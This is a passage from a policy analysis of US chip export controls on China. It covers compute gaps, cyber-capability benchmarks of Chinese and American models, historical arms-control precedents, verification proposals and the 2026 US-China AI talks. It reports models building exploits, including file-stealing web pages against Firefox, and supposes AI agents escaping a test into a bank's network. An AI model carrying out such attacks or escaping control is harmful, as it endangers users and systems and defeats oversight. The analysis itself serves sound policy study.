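| Developers' statements | Reports of shortages and delays | A wish for subsidies, or an excuse for a late model |
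| Grey-market prices | A high premium in China | Unusually strong demand |
| Output of Chinese chips | Slow growth | The time any new industry needs |

The controls act directly on chips, so their effect should be clearest in computing power. Armed forces care more about what finished models can do, but those abilities also depend on people, data and methods.

### Computing power

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. That is about seven to one. The writer Dan Wang also puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

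A count by location leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The South China Morning Post put this capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, as cited by Avdeev (2026) in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that there were about 2 million H100-equivalents within China at the end of 2025, so renting may have added about half as much again. The newspaper expected the rented total to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it published that forecast before Washington restricted large rentals in November.

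The gap is also visible at single sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted cooling units to estimate how much power the servers could draw, and used Huawei's sales record to work out which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

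Money explains part of the difference. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, whereas Alibaba planned that February to spend about $53 billion over three years. But the controls also reduce what Chinese companies can spend. In November 2025 Tencent told investors it would invest less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips.

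### The lag between models

Britain's AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. The best open-weight model tested in its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed since 2025, when the institute measured lags of six to ten months.

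Later estimates of the gap are slightly longer. In October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones on Epoch's index of hacking ability, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Wang put the American lead in November at six to nine months.

AISI and Epoch compare open models with closed ones. Because the leading open models are Chinese, this is nearly a comparison of Chinese models with American ones, but a Chinese company might keep a better model to itself, and American developers have stronger models that they have not released. The lag in hacking may also differ from the lag in translation or planning.

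The most detailed comparison is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the UK AISI published in July with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers asked Moonshot's model to write a working attack for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
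|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the exploit benchmark | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

The American benchmark average comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. "Full control" means the attacker can run any code, the most severe result the benchmark records. Kimi K3 completed many of the earlier steps but never the last one. Distillation may explain part of this pattern, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A model trained on another model's answers can learn only from those it can collect, and American developers try to block the most dangerous answers.

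The assessment has several limits. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only a few tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability therefore rests on this one benchmark and has a wide margin of error. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

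Other published figures make the gap look small. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. These percentages compare test scores, which are close together when a test is easy for both sides. If one model answers 95 questions in a hundred correctly and another answers 92, the scores differ by about 3 per cent, but the weaker model makes 60 per cent more mistakes. On the exploit benchmark, which is a hard test, the two countries' models were 44 points apart.

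### Developers' statements and grey-market prices

Chinese developers have repeatedly described a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model lagged behind leading closed models in world knowledge because it was trained with less computing power. A company gains little by admitting this to other researchers, so the claim is fairly credible.

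In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all its overseas chips. Suppose that each new Moonshot model starts seven months behind the leaders and falls further behind until the company replaces it. Moonshot would then be ten months behind on average with a release every six months, and thirteen months behind with a release every twelve. Other Chinese developers would fill some of the gaps between its releases, so the added delay for China as a whole would be smaller.

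Grey-market prices give some indication of how hard the chips are to get. In July 2025 the Financial Times found that a smuggled server with eight B200 chips sold in China for about $490,000, roughly 50% more than in the United States. If a third of China's computing power is smuggled, as Epoch estimates, that premium would raise the country's average hardware cost by about a sixth. This would inconvenience a large company but not stop it from buying. However, the price predates the prosecutions and the rental rule of 2026, and it doesn't include the cost of doing without the maker's repairs and support.

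### What a lag of seven months means

A lag in months says little until it is compared with the speed of progress. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mainly on software tasks, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. The follower's share of the leader's task length is then:

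share = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Follower's share | If the leader manages 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 46% | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 26% | 7 hours |
| 9 months | 18% | 4.8 hours |
| 12 months | 10% | 2.7 hours |

If a rival is seven months behind the leader, its models can now handle tasks about a quarter as long as the leader's models can. In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks models could handle was doubling about every seven months, so the same lag would have meant tasks half as long. As progress speeds up, a rival can therefore stay the same number of months behind while its models fall further behind in what they can do.

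The ratio is more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every assumption tested, but that the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 per cent change in the doubling time would put the follower's share between 22 and 29 per cent.

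Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies, he calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 to 41 times too long for tasks that a model must complete 80% of the time. If tests exaggerate both countries' models equally, the ratio between them still holds, but both countries' models are much less capable in practice. The ratio also depends on the assumption that a lag measured in hacking applies to other long tasks.

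### Why the lag may matter less, or more, for military use

Armed forces don't use a model on the day it comes out. Anthropic needed 18 months to get security clearance in the United States. If a Chinese unit could put a downloaded model into service within 11 months of its release, and an American unit took 18, the Chinese unit could have its model in service just as soon, even if that model came out seven months later. Some tasks, such as translating intercepted messages or tracking spare parts, require only a certain level of ability, and a model that far exceeds it may add little.

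The followers' models can already do some dangerous tasks. Epoch's researchers gave GLM 5.3, a newer Zhipu model, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Without human help, the model deduced the flaws from the fixes and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. Bogaart and colleagues report that it succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this against Chrome, and Kimi K3 had also failed against Chrome's engine.

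A few months can matter more in a contest between two capable states, as they did in AISI's Zero Energy test. A state with earlier access to the best models can find and repair flaws in its own systems, or find and exploit flaws in its rival's. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models, which was four to seven months in mid-2026, as the time defenders have to prepare.

Parrack argues that the main American advantage is its stock of chips, rather than a few months of research, because more chips can run more AI researchers, more experiments and, if necessary, more military agents at once. If two states had equally good models, one with seven times the computing power could run about seven times as many copies. The extra copies would help an army that wants to analyse every intercepted call, or a cyber command that wants to test thousands of networks, even if there were no lag between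 the two states' models.

None of these measurements covers what the Chinese military has. Public models show roughly what it could adopt, but how many chips it has and how well it uses them remain unknown.

### The case that weak enforcement blunted the controls

Supporters of strict controls argue that the policy has never had a fair test. Grunewald estimates that almost half of China's AI computing power comes from smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Figures from Epoch and the South China Morning Post together imply slightly more than half. Nanos and colleagues argue that smuggling is now undeniable.

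By a rough calculation, tighter enforcement that held a rival to a seventh of the leader's computing power might keep it about twelve months behind. Better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and new computing capacity is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together these increase a developer's effective computing power about sevenfold each year.

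The measured lag is shorter, at four to nine months. Distillation, published research and the division of American chips among several competing companies could all account for the difference. If strict enforcement had halved China's computing power, its lag would be about four months longer by the same calculation. At the rate of progress METR reports, that would more than halve the length of the tasks Chinese models could do relative to American ones. This is only a rough estimate, because the calculation assumes that a model's quality depends only on total computing power.

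The rental rule of November 2026 is closer to an experiment because it restricted access suddenly. Within days Moonshot gave up a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia, and Tencent expected a delay to its Hunyuan model, according to *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (Radar Digital, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

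These reactions are strong evidence that rented chips mattered to Chinese developers. They don't yet show that Chinese models have become worse, since the models now in training will come out in 2027. It will also be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown because, as Parekh points out, the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggling, rental and distillation in the same month.

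### The case that controls encouraged efficiency and Chinese chips

Critics reply that scarcity led Chinese developers to use computing more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with weakened connections, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese companies as taking a leaner approach while American ones spend heavily on computing. AISI found that, at advertised prices, one long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress. Prices depend on profit margins and subsidies as well as efficiency, so the differences in computing could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

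More efficient methods help a follower catch up only if the leader doesn't adopt them too. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and an American company with seven times as many chips can use them the next day. Methods had already been improving quickly for a decade before the 2022 controls. A shortage of chips may have sped up this progress in China, but the progress has not made up for the shortage, since Chinese developers still say they need more chips.

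The argument about home-grown chips is stronger, because the controls gave Huawei large customers that had preferred Nvidia. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, cites experts who expected the newest restrictions to reduce China's access to chips in the short term and increase Beijing's incentive to develop its own.

Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equal to roughly 690,000 H100s. That is about as much computing power as Epoch thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. But much of the silicon in Huawei's chips may have come from abroad. Each 910C uses two pieces of silicon and each older 910B uses one, so Huawei's sales of 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs needed about 2.4 million pieces. TSMC had unknowingly made more than 2 million for Huawei. Some of those will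 have failed in assembly, and Chinese factories made some of the pieces Huawei used, but the sales figures greatly overstate how far China can replace foreign factories.

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's new capacity does, Huawei's would have to grow fivefold a year to catch up in four to five years. Huawei presented a faster schedule for its new chips in September 2026, but Somala and Bye think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit the ways it could expand most.

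Chip quality is a further obstacle. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. China is also more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, according to Epoch research cited in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

Chinese chips have so far replaced only part of what the controls took away. The policy could still backfire in the 2030s if China's chip industry becomes able to supply itself and export to other countries, which might leave Washington with less influence than if it had kept selling. The controls on lithography and memory are meant to prevent this, and Huawei's progress depends more on them than on whether Nvidia may sell a particular chip.

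### The case that computing power is the wrong thing to control

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), by two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disputes both camps' assumption that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the computing power that went into it. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials adopted this belief partly because they can easily count and license chips, but not users' intentions.

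Gupta and Reddie's best examples are small military systems. Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on Nvidia computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No limit on frontier chips would prevent either use. Gupta and Reddie also point to DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which their developers trained on chips that complied with the rules.

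Gupta and Reddie's political argument is that Washington has never specified which harm the controls should prevent, so officials can move a threshold whenever industrial or diplomatic priorities change. They cite the December 2025 decision to let China buy H200s, which officials debated in terms of revenue and competitiveness rather than what a Chinese user might do with the chips. The later truces with Beijing, in which both sides traded controls, fit this argument well.

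The evidence about hacking counts against the broader claim that chip controls fail to limit general-purpose models. The models that performed best on the exploit benchmark came from the companies with the most computing power, and rivals with less of it failed at the most dangerous step. Computing power is not the only difference between them, but it is clearly relevant. It also determines how many copies of a model a state can run. The small-model examples therefore show only that chip controls miss many weapons.

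Gupta and Reddie would instead define AI weaponisation by a person's intent to cause harm, or by a system's immediate ability to do so, and measure that ability with regularly updated tests. Such tests could catch an efficient model like DeepSeek's V3, which was far below the American threshold for model weights. But they could replace the thresholds for finished models more easily than those for hardware, because officials have to license a chip before anyone knows which models it will train. Even with finished models, a developer may already have released an open-weight model by the time a test shows that it is dangerous.

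### Costs to the controlling side

American companies have lost sales, and the damage reached beyond the chipmakers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers of the Chinese companies under export controls lost about $130 billion in stock market value. The suppliers also earned less, cut jobs and dropped some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The study found no sign that the suppliers had replaced the lost trade by moving supply chains home or to friendly countries.

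Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue. The company's total revenue still grew by more than half the following year because demand elsewhere was strong. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a processor it cannot sell to China, so the controls cost it less than the lost orders suggest. Makers of chipmaking tools have fewer alternative buyers, because China has been building more chip factories than most of their other customers.

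The controls also do harm that doesn't appear in company accounts. China responded partly by limiting rare earths, which threatened American car and arms makers, and companies in friendly countries now wait months for licences. Gupta and Reddie add that the burden is uneven, because small laboratories often can't afford the lawyers and secure buildings that large companies can. Developers in poorer countries may have to rent foreign AI services because they cannot buy the chips to build their own.

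## Could states limit the spread by agreement?

Some of these problems arise because one government imposes the controls and others have to adapt. American companies would lose fewer customers to other suppliers if those suppliers adopted the same limits, and China would have less reason to retaliate if it accepted limits too. States have tried to reach such agreements over earlier technologies, and in some cases one supplier has acted alone.

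### CoCom and the supercomputer limits

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). When it ended, CoCom had 17 members: Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no treaty, but its delegates met in Paris and kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and dual-use goods. Any member could block another's request to sell a listed item.

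The committee lasted because its members feared the same enemy, made most of the advanced goods that enemy wanted, and sold little to it. In the early years many also needed American aid, and a 1951 law let Washington withhold it from countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The members still disagreed about China. From 1952 they restricted more exports to China than to the Soviet Union, but in 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions to increase trade, and others followed. Companies also broke the rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the members saw little reason to continue.

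Advanced chips and chipmaking machines also come from a few companies, mostly in allied countries. But the Soviet Union bought only a few per cent of Western exports, while China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 and can retaliate by withholding rare earths. China also publishes capable models of its own, which an agreement among Western suppliers cannot restrict.

A fixed limit soon becomes outdated in a fast-moving industry, as the supercomputer export limits of the 1990s show. The United States, which had coordinated with Japan on supercomputers since the 1980s, measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 it required a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there. By early 2002 the limit had risen to 190,000 MTOPS, which for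 military buyers meant it had doubled about every eleven months.

Officials repeatedly raised the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough to fall under the export rules. Buyers could also link many unrestricted machines into a cluster. Congress slowed the updates in 1997 by making the president wait 180 days before a new limit took effect, so for months at a time companies needed permission to sell machines that were already common.

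The limits on AI chips face some of the same pressure. By October 2023 they covered the RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card for video games. The officials of the 1990s were worried about fairly fixed tasks, such as simulating a nuclear explosion, and cheap machines soon became good enough for them. But the computing power needed to train a frontier model rises every year, so a chip limit can hold a rival back from the frontier for longer than it can keep the rival from gaining any particular ability, such as breaking into a weakly defended network.

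### Encryption and satellite navigation

The American encryption controls, which Washington largely abandoned in 2000, allowed companies to export most software only with short keys, usually 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

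Foreign customers could easily find better encryption elsewhere. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The controls also harmed Americans for years afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export keys, which programmers had never removed.

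Frontier models have fewer foreign substitutes, because they are much harder to make, but published weights are just as easy to copy.

With the Global Positioning System (GPS), the United States controlled the service itself. The Pentagon deliberately added errors to the civilian signal that could put a position off by about 100 metres, and kept an accurate signal for its own forces. Engineers got around this with ground stations at precisely known locations, which measured the error and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such stations to help ships, so the government was paying to correct errors it had added.

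President Clinton ended the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals in May 2000. Although this made the American signal more accurate, China launched its first BeiDou navigation satellites later that year, and European governments approved Galileo in 2002, because they wanted a system that nobody else could switch off.

Allies also looked for substitutes after the June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models, but access to AI is easier to deny selectively than GPS accuracy was. The errors in the civilian GPS signal affected users everywhere, including Americans, whereas an AI developer can close a single customer's account. A government may be more tempted to threaten a cutoff that would not affect its own citizens.

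### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most proposals for an AI agreement follow the precedent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Five states keep their nuclear weapons and promise to pursue disarmament. The other members give up such weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras so that they will notice if material goes missing. The agency aims to detect a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, and to do so within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon.

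In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly explains the smaller number, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to want a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors missed before 1991 because they visited only declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency later drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary.

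Audits can detect plutonium theft because some of the material is missing, but copying a weights file leaves the original in place. The computing power needed for a given AI ability also falls over time, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant. About 32,000 H100s can train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days. If better methods keep halving the requirement every eight months, then in five years fewer than 200 could train an equally good model, also in 90 days. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their limits on computing power and visiting more sites.

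### The Wassenaar Arrangement and supplier coalitions

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996. Its 42 members agree on common control lists, and each enforces them under its own law. Unlike CoCom's members, they cannot block one another's sales. They also have no common enemy. Russia has belonged from the start, and China has never joined.

Members change the lists by consensus, so Russia can block any new entry. Western officials say it has blocked many proposals since invading Ukraine in 2022. Russia has little reason to approve limits on advanced chips or AI that other members would apply mainly to Russia and China.

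Wassenaar moved slowly on software even before the invasion. Scher considers its 2013 entry on "intrusion software", tools for breaking into computers, the closest precedent for multilateral controls on a category of software. Security researchers objected that the wording could require a licence to report a flaw to a colleague abroad. Members added exemptions in 2017, and the United States did not put its version into force until 2022. An entry for general-purpose models would be harder to write, because the same model can find flaws, repair them and answer customers' letters.

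Governments that agree on controls have therefore begun to bypass Wassenaar. Each adopts nearly the same control in its own law, without waiting for Russia to agree. Britain, France, Spain and others did this for quantum computers. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment to its list, and waived the licence for exports to countries with equivalent controls. This gives a country that joins easier trade with the others. The European Union added similar items to its common list a year later.

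The limits on chipmaking machines depend on a coalition of this kind. Such a coalition can act faster than Wassenaar, and no adversary has a veto. But a member can leave or interpret the rules loosely, and exporters must follow several slightly different national laws.

### Proposals to trade access for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips as an incentive, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used access to civilian nuclear technology. Governments would first require their own developers to report large training runs in advance, protect their weights and submit to outside tests. An International AI Agency would then check that national rules met a common standard, promote research and share the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the standard could import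 the most advanced chips. Officials would begin with a registry and a unique identity for each chip, then add random audits and eventually security features inside the chips.

Belfield thinks such an agreement would suit chips better than nuclear goods, because fewer companies make chips. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The plan assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if developers learned to train these models with far less, or to spread training across many small sites.

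*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could stop dangerous training runs everywhere. It would combine chip tracking, limits on production and exports, and hardware that blocks computing beyond a set amount or needs a renewable licence to keep working. The thresholds it cites from regulatory proposals include 10^20 operations per second for a cluster and 10^25 operations for a training run.

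A limit on cluster size would not be enough. A cluster at the first threshold contains about 100,000 H100s and, at 40 per cent of peak speed, would reach the second threshold in three days, but about 3,200 H100s could reach it in 90 days. Inspectors would therefore also have to know how long much smaller clusters had been running, and on what work. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the thresholds as methods improve, using broad tests of what models can do with a given amount of computing.

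The bargain would appeal most to countries such as Malaysia, Brazil or India, which want chips but cannot make them. Importers in Malaysia and Brazil must now wait while American officials judge whether those importers might help China. Under Belfield's plan, a country could earn reliable access by accepting inspectors. But the supplier would have to keep its side of the bargain, and importers have seen the United States announce and then drop country-by-country caps on chips, cut off access to a model overnight, and make concessions on export controls in exchange for rare earths. Importers can also download Chinese models without accepting any inspection.

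China has less reason to accept. Its government already limits purchases of American chips to protect Chinese producers. It would also be unlikely to join a system in which Americans and their allies certify whether it qualifies, unless inspectors had the same access to American data centres. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five nuclear-armed members to accept inspections, but an AI treaty that exempted the United States and China would leave out most of the computing power it was meant to limit.

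### What inspectors could verify

Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, asks how governments could check compliance with a halt to developing superintelligence. Limiting chips would not be enough, because models would still improve through better methods and data, so Scher also examines 28 ways to verify limits on research. The table combines some of these with methods of tracking chips and data centres.

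| What an agreement might limit | How inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Factory records, a registry, location checks | Chips that smugglers moved before the agreement |
| Large data centres | Satellite pictures, power use, visits | Smaller or hidden sites |
| Large training runs | Review of code, data and chip activity at declared sites | Runs at undeclared sites |
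| Use of AI to do research | Software that scans a model's requests and answers | Disguised requests, and private copies of the model |
| Small experiments | No reliable method | One ordinary AI server is enough |
| New ideas | Whistleblowers, interviews, espionage | Researchers who keep quiet |

The small experiments are very hard to detect. One server with eight H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, can do 10^21 operations in under four days. That is enough for about half of the methods behind two leading models. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

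Someone doing research in secret would still need many chips to test whether an idea works in a large model, which gives inspectors a second chance to detect it. They could review large training runs at declared sites for undisclosed methods. Software could check the code and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not learn the company's other secrets. A government could still hide its experiments, but it would struggle to use the results in its largest data centres.

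A state could use its chips in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. The first task would be to count existing chips. Epoch's range for smuggled computing power in China spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, some forty times what a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. America's financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agency could offer similar rewards, and asylum for an informant's family. It could also have the right to inspect any site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such inspections, but none ever has, perhaps because a demand amounts to a public accusation.

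Informants will be less useful if AI does most of the research, because a project that runs a hundred copies of a model instead of employing a hundred scientists may need only a few people who could talk. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut work on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A government's own criminal law would not deter it from ordering the work in secret. Scher also warns that officials could turn the same monitoring against political opponents and lawful research.

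A limit on the largest training runs at known data centres therefore looks feasible if both sides admit inspectors. A halt to research does not look feasible yet, because several of the methods it would require still need years of development.

### The US–China talks of 2026

Talks between Washington and Beijing have so far been much more modest than these proposals. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), the visit moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* finds uncertain promise in the new channels for consultation.

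In July, when Reuters reported plans for an official AI dialogue, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared falling behind. According to Asia Times (2026), they also pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. They expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway, as it did in November.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. Including AI in trade talks makes it easy to trade concessions on AI safety for concessions on tariffs, but it also puts AI before officials who meet often.

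Trump lowered expectations before he received Xi in Washington that month, saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House's account, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives China's.

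Accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more. Bessent described an agreement on military AI in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported no such agreement in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
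|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again by November; a channel for incidents; both sides will call AI "super intelligence" | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again in November; a channel for incidents; nothing about a new name |
| Shenzhen, November | Both leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi said the two countries should coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control; nothing about military use |

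The September accounts match on every substantive point, so both governments probably accept those commitments. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese bank's network, a quick message could keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But it would also reveal that the company had lost control, and perhaps how the agents got in. Without rules agreed beforehand, officials might wait too long to send it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

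The November agreement is weaker evidence of a shared commitment, because only one side has described it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. Inspectors could hardly verify it anyway, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software change can turn one into the other.

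Xinhua's report on Shenzhen also does not mention the dialogue that was due that month. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition makes an international agency unlikely during his presidency but leaves room for narrower arrangements between the United States and China. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

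### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

The United States and China could make a narrower agreement on threats to both governments. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety talks even if it does not trust China, share its frontier models or slow down. A terrorist who used a model to attack power stations or design a pathogen could harm either country. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar case in their plan for nonproliferation.

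Rivals have cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons before. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, and both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

The danger from unskilled attackers is also growing. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that fairly unsophisticated groups can now rent a capable model and run intrusion attempts continuously. In the July tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Most campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, so better basic security would stop many of them without any agreement.

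However, the two countries would give up different things. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese companies would lose foreign users if both countries promised to withhold dangerous weights, while American companies could go on selling access to closed models. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington's safety proposals were meant to weaken a competitor. Washington might have to offer something in return, such as tighter checks on who uses American closed models, which criminals also reach by buying stolen or resold accounts.

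Each government may also want to keep some of the abilities it would deny to others. Intelligence services use hacking tools and sometimes work through criminal groups, and a ban on publishing model weights would not prevent either. If two governments exchanged detailed tests for dangerous abilities, each would learn what the other feared and perhaps how to carry it out. They could instead agree on broad categories of danger, test their own companies' models, and warn each other about attacks by third parties.

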